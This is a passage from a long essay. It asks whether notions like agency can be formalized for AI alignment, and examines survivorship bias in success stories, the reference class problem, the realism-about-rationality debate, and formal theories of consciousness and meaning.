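Abandoned definitions rarely leave a trace in the record, while experimental refutations of theories often do. Students still learn, for example, why chemists gave up phlogiston.

Altair then clarified that "experiments" in the original claim had meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether a conjecture's assumptions match the real world, and intends to look for concrete applications once there is a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work there was no such theory, and Altair wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Altair also remarked that even more work is discarded before it becomes a theorem than afterwards, which is a rare first-hand report of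 the failures missing from the historical record.

Another reader, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists often criticise for making no testable predictions. Altair replied that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with Altair's view that experiments on existing models are no use to agent foundations. Cole Wyeth reported a successful prediction, that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at predicting the kind of data that Solomonoff's theory describes. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", but the example shows that theoretical work in this area can produce predictions that could have failed.

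Mateusz Bagiński suggested an outcome between success and failure. Altair's comparison had persuaded him that thinking alone might be enough, but he thought the study of agency could also resemble that of complex systems, where people prove some neat results and have to observe or simulate the rest. Surprising data can also guide theory in that field. For example, biologists had measured how an animal's energy use grows with its body mass before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the pattern from the geometry of the networks that carry nutrients through the body.

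### Where selection enters

An essayist choosing examples may leave out failures, but many failed attempts have been forgotten long before then. In 1936, the year of Turing's paper, the psychologist Kurt Lewin published *Principles of Topological Psychology*. Lewin drew a person's situation as a map of regions and described goals and obstacles using the paths and boundaries between them. Psychologists still read Lewin on motivation and group behaviour, but few use the topology. People cite Turing's paper rather than Lewin's book, even though Lewin's attempt to describe goals mathematically is much closer to what alignment researchers want than anything in Turing's paper.

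Other questions are named only after someone has answered them. Altair writes that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A reader, gjm, doubted this and thought Turing's practical work grew out of the theory. Another, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed the theory to solve the Entscheidungsproblem and that others later found it convenient. Altair admitted to not being very confident about the history. The title of Turing's paper supports dsj's account, and in 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living.

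If dsj is right, "What is computation?" is partly a later description of what Turing achieved. Someone listing the great vague questions in 1930 would surely have included life and consciousness, but might not have thought of computation. This distorts any count of successes and failures, because a question that people name only after answering it can never be recorded as a failure.

People also change the question to fit the answer they found. One of aysja's examples is Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose atoms have a fixed order that doesn't repeat and can therefore carry information. The prediction was brilliant, and DNA roughly fits it. But Schrödinger made it in a 1944 book called *What Is Life?*, and biologists still don't agree on a definition of life. His work counts as a success if the question was how cells store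 hereditary information, but not if it was what life is.

Selection can also bias the evidence against the optimists. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that philosophy consists of the subjects where people don't agree on clear criteria for success, and that they stop calling a subject philosophy once they do. Physics, for instance, was once called "natural philosophy". If this is right, a critic who finds almost no solutions in a list of open philosophical questions has made the same mistake in reverse, because the solved questions are no longer classed as philosophy.

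### How little a chosen list proves

Finally, someone writes an essay and picks a few successes to include. The effect of this selection can be calculated. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) says that a listener should consider both what a speaker reports and how the speaker decided what to report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

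Zack M. Davis's essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) works out what the listener should conclude. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each one doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the speaker reports all the heads and none of the tails, the remaining seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

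Writers who list past formalizations usually give a few good examples and stop. Suppose a speaker who has seen ten flips of a coin always names three heads if there were at least three. Ten flips produce at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, and 70% of the time if it favours tails. Hearing three heads named therefore raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to only 59%.

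Suppose there have been, say, 200 vague questions, each with the same independent chance p of being formalized, and an author cites five that were. If the author had picked the five questions at random, the chance that all of them had been formalized would be p⁵. This result would be (0.5 / 0.05)⁵ = 100,000 times as likely if p were 50% as it would be if p were 5%, so it would be overwhelming evidence for the higher rate.

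An author who picks from all the successes needs only five of them to exist. The probability of that is

P(at least 5) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = 4, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 200. The table compares the two ways of choosing examples.

| Success rate | Chance that five random draws are all successes | Chance that at least five successes exist |
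|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 97% |
| 2% | 1 in 313 million | 37% |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1 in 320 billion | 0.35% |

If the five examples were chosen because they succeeded, the likelihood ratio between a 50% success rate and a 5% one is 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of 50.7%. If the same five examples had been drawn at random, that probability would have risen to 99.999%.

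The list still has some value as evidence. A rate of 0.5% would produce five successes only about once in 280 tries, so the list is strong evidence against a rate that low. The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that arguing convincingly for a false claim takes some work, and that for many false claims nobody with ordinary resources could do it. In this case, an author would run out of examples if success were extremely rare.

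A longer list is stronger evidence, so Wentworth's long list of formalized notions counts for more than Soares's short one. If an author could name 20 successes among the 200 questions, a 5% rate would be hard to believe, because it would produce at least that many only about 0.27% of the time. But this depends heavily on the assumed number of questions. With 2,000 questions, a 5% rate would produce about 100 successes, and even a 0.5% rate would produce at least five about 97% of the time. A list of successes gives a minimum for how many there have been, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many attempts there were.

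The calculation also assumes that authors would choose successes whatever the true rate was. The philosopher Kotzen (2012) explains why this matters in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, starting from an example by the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a large fish and wonders whether most fish in the pond are large. If the holes in the net are too big to hold small fish, the catch is no evidence either way. But if an assistant who knows the pond chose that net because most of the fish are large, and would otherwise have brought one with small holes, then the choice of net is evidence that most of the fish are large. Kotzen concludes that people should ask how probable each hypothesis makes the combination of the observation and the method used to collect it.

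An optimistic essay could be evidence in the same way. If its author had surveyed the whole history of vague questions and would have written the essay only if most attempts had succeeded, then its existence would support a high success rate even if it named just five cases. Neither Soares nor Wentworth reports such a survey. Without one, readers have little reason to move far from the ratio of 1.03.

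### What is left of the argument

The objection does not weaken the claim that vague notions can be formalized, since Turing's definition would be just as good even if a thousand similar projects had failed.

Survivorship bias removes most of the support for the claim that people usually succeed at formalization. Soares's "pretty good track record" may be accurate, but the examples would look almost the same if 19 out of 20 attempts had failed. They also give little support to the claim that people usually succeed within a few decades, since authors can choose quick successes as easily as any others.

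The calculation also doesn't affect the claim that engineers need a theory to build powerful AI safely, but that claim may have its own selection problem. Wentworth cites markets and ciphers that people got wrong because they lacked a theory. People have also made many things safe enough by trial and error, but those successes rarely make memorable stories.

The objection gives pessimists little support. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument, and a likelihood ratio near 1 is no evidence for a low success rate either, since it leaves people about where they started. The anonymous commenter overlooks this when writing that the approach Altair describes "has indeed failed universally". This is also a claim about frequency, supported only by a few chosen cases and no count.

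## The view that the problem should be judged directly

Some people doubt that even a fair count of past cases would tell us what to expect from alignment. Optimists, who cite a record of success, and their critics, who say the record is biased, both assume it would. The doubters argue that alignment belongs to many classes of problem at once, that the success rates of these classes probably differ a great deal, and that people can't tell from the record which class to use. They think people should instead ask whether goals and reasoning are the kind of thing that has an exact theory. The user aysja leaned this way when arguing that a low base rate shouldn't rule out a whole approach.

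### One case, many classes

In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption was to live to sixty-one. The man belongs to two groups, Englishmen and people with consumption, and their survival rates differ. Narrowing the class doesn't solve this, because the narrowest class that fits him contains only him. Its rate is either 0 or 1, and nobody can know which until he dies or turns sixty-one.

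Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a fault of frequentism, the theory that a probability is the share of cases in a class that turn out a given way. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the rival theories have the same fault. The classical theory divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, so the probability depends on how they are divided, which is why Bertrand's problem about a random chord of a circle has three answers. In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a statement, so it changes with the evidence included. In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. A coin's tendency to land heads may be one half if the set-up is "someone tosses this coin", but close to 0 or 1 if the set-up includes the exact force of the toss.

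The remaining theory is that probabilities are degrees of belief. If beliefs only have to obey Kolmogorov's axioms, the reference class problem doesn't arise, but the axioms give no guidance either, because they allow a person to be 1% or 99% sure that the Englishman will reach sixty-one. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, the believer has to choose which frequencies to match, and the problem returns. So Hájek allows that some accounts of probability escape the problem, but only those too empty to guide anyone.

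Hájek proposes to treat every probability as conditional. The Englishman then has one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and neither is his "real" chance. An insurer still has to decide which one to use, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

Nearly all of this applies to formalization. The chance that people will formalize "goal" may be low given that philosophers have argued about it for centuries, but it may be much higher given that engineers already build machines that seem to have goals. But the argument also applies to people who want to judge alignment directly. They also end up with a degree of belief, and if that belief must meet any standard beyond consistency, they need to say which past experience supports it.

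An insurer, unlike alignment researchers, can compare its predictions with thousands of deaths and correct the classes that predict badly. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once makes the reference class problem milder, and that statistical tools can then keep it small. But alignment is an individual case, and according to the paper, the tools can't solve the problem for individual cases.

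### A parallel dispute about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had a very similar argument. Scientific realists, who think that our best theories are at least roughly true, say that the success of these theories would be a miracle if they were false. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, predicts the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. Anti-realists answer with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. The philosopher Larry Laudan guessed that there were about six of these for every successful theory that has survived.

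Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both sides ignore the base rate, which is the share of candidate theories that are true. They imagine a test that detects a disease in everyone who has it, but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, the test will be positive for that person and about 50 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of being ill, although most people, including many doctors, guess far higher. Likewise, if true theories are rare among the candidates, most successful theories could be false even if success is an excellent test of truth. Laudan's list also omits the base rate. Many successful theories may have failed because true ones were rare in the past, and today's candidates may be better.

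Nobody knows how common true theories are. Historians can't list all the theories that scientists once considered, and they don't agree on what to count. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given how much it changed over time and from one physicist to another. Counting only the theories that scientists hold today would repeat the error of judging funds by the ones still operating, because scientists kept those theories partly for their success.

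They then argue that the realist faces a dilemma. To know the share of true theories, the realist would need an independent way of telling which theories are true, and so wouldn't need the argument from success. Without knowing the share, the realist has to assume that it is fairly high, which the anti-realist denies.

The lists of past formalizations resemble the realists' argument, and the critics' lists of failures resemble Laudan's. In both debates, it is also hard to decide what to count. For example, "What is probability?" might be one question, which Kolmogorov answered, or several, of which he answered one.

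But the dilemma carries over poorly to formalization. A true theory shows no further sign of being true, so nobody could count the true ones even with a complete list of candidates. Successful formalizations are easier to identify, because logicians can see that they all use Turing's definition and psychologists can see that they don't use Lewin's topology. Some cases are doubtful, such as Solomonoff's theory of induction, but people can often tell a success from a failure. They can also learn how often past attempts succeeded without first knowing whether "goal" will be formalized. The base rate of formalization is unknown because nobody has counted and much of the record is lost, which is a smaller obstacle than the one realists face.

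Some philosophers also reject the charge against the realists. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the disease example assumes a random draw from the population, and that nobody draws theories at random. But Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds one well-known defence of the realists inadequate and sees little hope for any version of their argument that relies only on probabilities.

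Alignment researchers could make both replies. They chose "agent" and "goal" because these notions looked promising, so the success rate for all vague notions may underestimate theirs. That is a fair objection to using the crudest base rate, but a better rate would require finding out how often notions that looked promising were successfully formalized.

Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments, which cover all of mature science, with "retail" arguments about particular things. Physicists who argued about atoms in the early twentieth century looked at Jean Perrin's experiments on particles jostling in a liquid, not at how often theories of atoms turn out to be true. Retail arguments may use base rates when researchers can measure them. To show that they had found the W particle, for instance, physicists had to know how often other collisions would look the same, and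 they could work that out from well-tested theories. People who hold the third position want a retail argument about agency.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo's attempt to judge the problem directly set off a long discussion among alignment researchers. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but none of them can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thinks no such equation exists, since it would have to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

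People with this mindset tend to believe, for example, that there is one ideal theory of decision-making, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they do no harm. Ngo says that these ideas seem natural to someone who expects intelligence to resemble momentum, not that they are all false.

The history of science makes Ngo "quite optimistic" about using mathematics to describe things in general, but less so about intelligent thought in particular. In the comments, however, Ngo described the sceptical view as the default and asked why intelligence should be formalizable at all, adding "Most things aren't!" Both remarks can be true if mathematics is useful for describing most subjects but provides a simple theory of only a few. Ngo also granted that anyone who thinks most things can be formalized should start from the opposite default. So although Ngo's argument is about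 the nature of intelligence, it still starts from an estimate of how often formalization works.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thought the contrast was wrong. Fitness is the expected number of descendants of an organism or gene, which is clear enough wherever "descendant" is clear. Momentum isn't perfectly defined either, since its definition fails in some of the curved spacetimes that general relativity allows. Scientists have built good mathematical models from fuzzy concepts such as "atom" and "demand".

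Daniel Filan, another participant, mentioned the Price equation, which shows how much of Ngo's example is already mathematical. In the simplest case, where offspring have exactly the same trait as their parent, it gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how much w and z rise and fall together. Suppose four self-fertilising plants are 10, 10, 12 and 12 cm tall and leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 offspring. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average height should rise by half a centimetre, from 11 to 11.5 cm. Two of the offspring are 10 cm tall and six are 12 cm, which does average 11.5 cm.

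The equation is exact, but it needs offspring counts as input and doesn't explain why taller plants leave three times as many offspring, which is the part Ngo said nobody could write down. Ngo similarly replied to Kosoy that intelligence can be defined as average performance on a wide range of tasks, but a way of measuring something is not yet a model of how it works. Ngo added that an abstract theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy answered that it might help someone who had to build a bird-like machine from scratch, and that car engineers rely on mechanics and chemistry, especially to avoid rare explosions that testing would miss.

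Abram Demski accepted that rationality is probably more like fitness than like momentum, but didn't see why this should count against studying it, since biologists were right to want a theory of evolution. He suggested that a better contrast with momentum would be the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Population genetics uses unrealistic assumptions, such as generations that never overlap, but it is still a mathematical theory with further theories built on it. Few people would expect research on the bystander effect to produce a theory like that.

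The change of example mattered. Filan had imagined that, if Ngo was right, theories of rationality would be about as exact as explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England. Rohin Shah had pictured something similar, while Demski had pictured population genetics, and they argued for some time before noticing the difference. Someone who judges a problem by what it resembles has to choose the comparison, which is the reference class problem with a class of one. Such choices can be unstable. Ngo, for example, later moved sociology from the side of start-ups to the side of planets.

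Ngo eventually restated the objection in a way that depends less on the example. Some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. One organism can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, even for a creature that lives forever and has endless offspring. If intelligence is like this, a theory of perfectly rational agents may describe nothing. This version bears on Wentworth's hope for True Names, which are supposed to hold up under extreme optimization. Demski replied that much of agent foundations tries to make the ideal more realistic. Logical induction, for example, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it needs only a finite, though enormous, amount of computation. Ngo doubted that researchers would get far by starting from an ideal that might be incoherent.

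### Reasons to expect a mess

Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár raised the underlying question in 2010 and called it "the intelligibility of intelligence". They asked how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, the way much of physics does, and how far they must be a large collection of solutions to special cases.

Ngo argues for the second answer on the grounds that every known example is messy, including brains, the concepts people think with, and the neural networks that come closest to imitating human thought. Animals survive in new environments, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula. Similarly, people's ability to cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for does not necessarily mean that a simple principle underlies it.

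Paul Christiano's account of the mind supports the same conclusion. He warns against treating conscious deliberation as fundamental because, in his view, reflexes drive behaviour, and they produce and draw on deliberation. If he is right, a neat theory of ideal deliberation would leave out most of what determines how a person acts, and the same may be true for an AI.

Kosoy replies that a subject can have a simple theory even if individual examples are complicated. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets, but geologists can still have a fairly simple theory of the shapes of continents. A human brain is likewise one arbitrary example, and the theory of intelligence would be about minds in general. Kosoy also argues that such a theory should be especially simple, because rationality includes the rules by which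 people find the theories of physics. Ngo wasn't persuaded by this second argument, because people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game.

A reader who had once agreed with Kosoy gave a better reason for doubt: algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The standard way to multiply two square tables of numbers takes eight times as much work when the tables double in width. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes only about seven times as much, but is harder to understand. With later methods the work grows more slowly still, but they are far more complicated. The best methods of reasoning might likewise be long, intricate and nearly impossible to prove things about. Kosoy accepted that this could happen but said mathematicians could still have a clear theory of how much any method can achieve. That may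 not be enough for safety, because one can't infer an agent's goals from a limit on its performance.

Shah doubts that an imprecise theory of agents would help much because, in Shah's view, large engineering projects build one idea on another, and each has to be reliable enough that people can use it without thinking about the ideas beneath it. A programmer who adds two whole numbers in Python can trust the answer, but in C the sum may be too large for the space that holds it, so the programmer has to keep thinking about the machine. Shah expects theories of rationality to be more like C, and would be surprised if they had error margins narrow enough to be useful, since theories of deep learning mostly don't.

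Filan pointed out that engineers can plan for errors. Individual transistors fail, but computers keep working because their designers allowed for it. People have also built successful companies and governments using rather vague theories. Shah agreed, but thought these examples were only one step removed from the theory, whereas a safe AI would be at least two steps removed.

A person could hold either of these objections without the other. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that Ngo doubts whether there is a neat theory to find, while Shah doubts whether it would help much. How neat the theory has to be depends on its purpose. Rice and Manheim distinguish a theory that lets people build at least one advanced AI that they understand from a theory that predicts the behaviour of any AI. The first needs only one understandable design to exist, but the second has to cover every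 design, including trained networks whose workings nobody understands. The messiness of existing minds is therefore a much stronger argument against the second.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent posts on the forum LessWrong have returned to the question, partly in response to Altair. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (November 2025) describes the field as the search for a paradigm through thought experiments. It argues that nobody can learn about a superintelligence by trial and error if the first mistake can't be undone, so people must get their models right by deduction. The post rejects several existing models of an agent, including a loop of observing and acting, and proposes studying any system that influences outcomes. If the argument is sound, it shows how badly people need a theory, but it doesn't show that one exists.

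*We are confused about agency* takes its title from a common saying in agent foundations and gives about 65% confidence that the saying is wrong. It argues that economics, statistics, game theory and other fields already have powerful concepts for describing agents. What remains may be like the study of life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many separate mechanisms. On this account, people should work on the particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how a system can reliably allow others to correct it, rather than wait for one grand theory of agents with limited computing power.

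One critic compared this attitude to that of physicists before Einstein, who had useful equations for space and time and could have denied being confused about either. The critic saw the flaws in the current theory of ideal agents as clues to a better one. The post's author saw no reason to expect agency to be as elegant as physics. A second critic disagreed, writing that "in my experience" a flawed paradigm usually means that a better one can be found. This critic also thought that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limit is lifted. The author replied that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists. The second critic answered that the remark was not meant as a proof, and that the two were "disagreeing on priors".

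Both were trying to judge the problem by its nature, but they ended the discussion with different impressions of how often flawed theories give way to elegant ones.

In June 2026 the LessWrong user Fernand0 argued in a series of posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, that either agency is a well-defined subject like computability, in which case its theory will be a self-contained set of concepts and proofs, or it isn't. A subject could fail to be well defined because it refers to nothing, or because it mixes several unrelated subjects. Someone in 1800 who wanted a single theory of blue, covering lapis lazuli, the sky and the colour's meaning in Romantic poetry, would have been mixing unrelated subjects. Fernand0 concludes that calls for agent foundations to have more "empirical grounding" make no sense, because a real theory of agency wouldn't need it, and if there is no such theory,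 the experiments belong to some other subject.

The conclusion is too strong. Even if the finished theory needs no experiments, researchers may need them to find out which definitions are worth pursuing. Fernand0 allows for such work but places it outside the field, so the dispute is partly about labels. A commenter also pointed out that a theory meant to solve alignment has to describe the systems that pose the problem, even if its proofs are sound.

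Another post in the series calls for a refutation modelled on Immanuel Kant's attempt to list every way of defining God and show that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. Someone might similarly list the levels of abstraction at which people could define agency, and show that none has enough content to solve alignment. Such a proof would be the ideal form of direct judgement because it wouldn't need a base rate, but nobody has produced one. Fernand0 observes that people usually just fail at the task and give up. Turing's work suggests why a proof would be difficult. He could show that no method solves the Entscheidungsproblem only after defining what a method is, and a proof that agency has no useful theory would need a comparable definition of a useful theory of agency.

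*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* warns that people can dress up an imprecise idea in symbols. Its example is the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote about desire using graphs and equations that look like algebra but predict nothing. Several readers thought the comparison was unfair because agent foundations proves theorems. One commenter, who had once given a talk on the field, suggested a test that doesn't depend on analogies, such as the one between intelligence and momentum. If the mathematics applies to every agent, researchers should be able to find out whether language models use logical induction or update their beliefs as one of the theories describes. Researchers would learn something about the theories from either result. The commenter knew of only a few papers that came near such questions, mostly by asking a model what it would do.

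### How the count comes back

Magnus and Callender considered an objection to retail arguments that also applies here. If physicists were right to believe in atoms because the evidence had certain features, then anyone could argue that people should believe in whatever is supported by evidence with those features, and that would be a wholesale argument. Magnus and Callender replied that the features shared by all good retail arguments might form a list too long and varied for anyone to use.

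That reply works for atoms, because Perrin's experiments were evidence about atoms themselves, but it works less well for agency. The only direct proof that "goal" has a good formal theory would be the theory itself, and until somebody finds it, people have to rely on indirect signs. Altair takes it as a good sign that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. Kosoy takes it as a good sign that intelligence is general rather than one arbitrary case. Ngo takes it as a bad sign that every known example is messy. Nobody would have a reason to trust these signs if they had nothing in common with past cases.

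People learned the signs that a notion can be formalized largely from successes, so survivorship bias can affect these signs too. One sign is that the notion doesn't depend on a particular material. This is true of computation, which has a beautiful theory, but it is also true of money, which can be coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer, and economists still disagree about what counts as money. To know how much this sign is worth, someone would have to compare how often it appeared among notions that resisted formalization and among those that didn't.

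Partial results are better evidence because they concern the problem itself. For example, the theorem about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code is a real result about simple agents. But judging whether it will lead to a general theory or remain an isolated result again requires some idea of how often similar results have led to general theories.

Direct judgement can still improve greatly on a crude base rate, depending on how well the signs it relies on separate notions that can be formalized from those that can't. If someone starts from a success rate of 5% and becomes 50% confident, after studying agency closely, that people can formalize it, the signs they found must be 19 times as common among formalizable notions as among the rest. Someone who starts from 20% needs them to be only four times as common. Both ratios depend on how often the same signs appeared in notions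 that people tried to formalize and abandoned, and most of those cases are missing from the historical record.

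## Questions that were never settled: consciousness, meaning and knowledge

Some unsuccessful attempts at formalization are still in the record because people never gave them up. The best-known are attempts to formalize consciousness, meaning and knowledge. Researchers have written exact mathematical definitions for each, and they disagree mainly about whether those definitions capture what people wanted to know.

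### Consciousness

The most ambitious mathematical attempt to explain why some physical systems have experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and which systems do, is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. IIT starts from experience itself, whereas most theories start from the brain and look for the activity that accompanies experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), Larissa Albantakis and colleagues take as axioms five properties they consider true of every experience, then turn each into a requirement on physical systems, stated in terms of cause and effect.

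| Axiom | What it says about an experience | What it requires of a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | The system affects itself, not just other things |
| Information | It is this experience and not another | Its state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Nobody can divide the system without losing something |
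| Exclusion | It has definite limits | The system has definite borders |
| Composition | It has a structure | Parts of the system also have causes and effects, which overlap |

A later review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), counts six axioms, the sixth being that experience exists at all.

The theory's best-known quantity, φ (phi), measures integration. Roughly, researchers imagine cutting a system into parts and replacing the signals between the parts with random noise. They then calculate how much less they could infer about the system's previous and next states from its present state. They repeat this for every possible cut, and φ is the smallest loss they find.

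Suppose two switches copy each other at every step, and both are on, so both will certainly be on at the next step. If noise replaces the signal from the first switch to the second, the second has only a one in two chance of being on. The probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The loss for the previous state is the same, so φ is 1. Now suppose that each switch copies itself. The pair is just as predictable, but no signal passes between the switches, so separating them loses no information and φ is 0. According to IIT, the first pair has a minimal experience, while the second isn't a single system.

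If candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. Another quantity, capital Φ, adds up the contributions of the causes and effects within that system and is supposed to measure how conscious the system is. Nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways.

The theory is exact enough to have surprising consequences. In a 2014 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that simple arrangements of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Aaronson thought this refuted the theory, but Tononi replied that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. They agreed on the mathematics but had no shared way to find out whether a grid of gates has experiences.

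In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading theory, and argued that nobody could test its central claims, including claims about inactive circuits. Some researchers who don't accept the theory thought the label was unfair, since many young theories have parts that nobody can test yet. The two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

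By then, experimenters had tested some of IIT's predictions. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, at an event where the Cogitate Consortium presented its first results from testing IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. That theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a major role.

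Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the full results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team recorded 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

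| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back of the brain | At the front too | At the back, they told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture lasted. At the front, accuracy was about 70% for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and they could rarely tell which way a face was turned |
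| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Steady activity at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but the second burst at the front was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas with the front | Researchers found no lasting synchrony at the back, but some between the front and early visual areas |

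Each theory therefore passed some tests and failed others that were important to it. Weak measurements are unlikely to explain the missing second burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) points out that the same frontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and that other areas responded when pictures disappeared. The consortium declined to declare either theory refuted, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (February 2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues describe a plan to test the two theories again in mice and non-human primates.

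None of these measurements tested φ. Ferrante and colleagues concede that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises. A supporter could change those claims and keep the mathematics. An experiment can therefore contradict a formal theory's predictions without showing that its definition of consciousness is wrong.

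Meanwhile, the number of theories of consciousness has grown. Robert Lawrence Kuhn (2024), a broadcaster and writer, collected more than 200 in *A landscape of consciousness*, from purely physical accounts to ones in which mind is more basic than matter. Most aren't mathematical, and many don't compete directly, so the total exaggerates the number of serious rivals. Still, *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, from May 2026, warns that the growing number of theories makes agreement harder to reach.

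### Meaning

Questions about meaning concern how sounds and marks come to be about things, and how people understand sentences they have never heard before. The logician Alfred Tarski took a large step in 1933 by defining truth for formal languages, such as those of logic and arithmetic. He required a good definition to imply every statement of this form: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Since a language has infinitely many sentences, he couldn't list all of these statements, so he built the definition from parts. In outline, it first states what each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to. Then "not A" is true if A isn't, "A and B" is true if both A and B are, and "everything is F" is true if F applies to everything.

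Tarski deliberately restricted his definition of truth to formal languages. Suppose sentence L is "L is not true". His requirement then implies that L is true if and only if it isn't. He avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language inside a second, richer one, and he proved that the language of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. English speakers apply the word "true" to English sentences, so Tarski doubted that his method could work for everyday languages.

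His student Richard Montague was more hopeful. In papers published in the early 1970s, he treated parts of English as a formal language in which every rule for combining words comes with a rule for combining their meanings. "Every student" stands for the set of properties that all students have, and "Every student sleeps" is true if sleeping is one of those properties. To handle statements about what might have been, he took the meaning of a sentence to be a function that assigns it true or false in each possible situation.

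This definition gives "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem the same meaning, because both are true in every possible situation. It therefore implies that anyone who believes the first also believes the second, even someone who died before Fermat was born. Kolmogorov's axioms have a similar flaw, since they give both statements a probability of 1. Linguists have proposed alternatives, including systems that distinguish situations more finely and others that define a sentence's meaning as the way it changes what a listener takes for granted.

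Montague explained how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, but he left a larger gap by saying little about how words get their meanings. In his system, "student" stands for students. Tarski's definition of truth also takes as given what names refer to. Alignment researchers face the same gap when they need to explain what makes a variable in an AI's model refer to a real apple.

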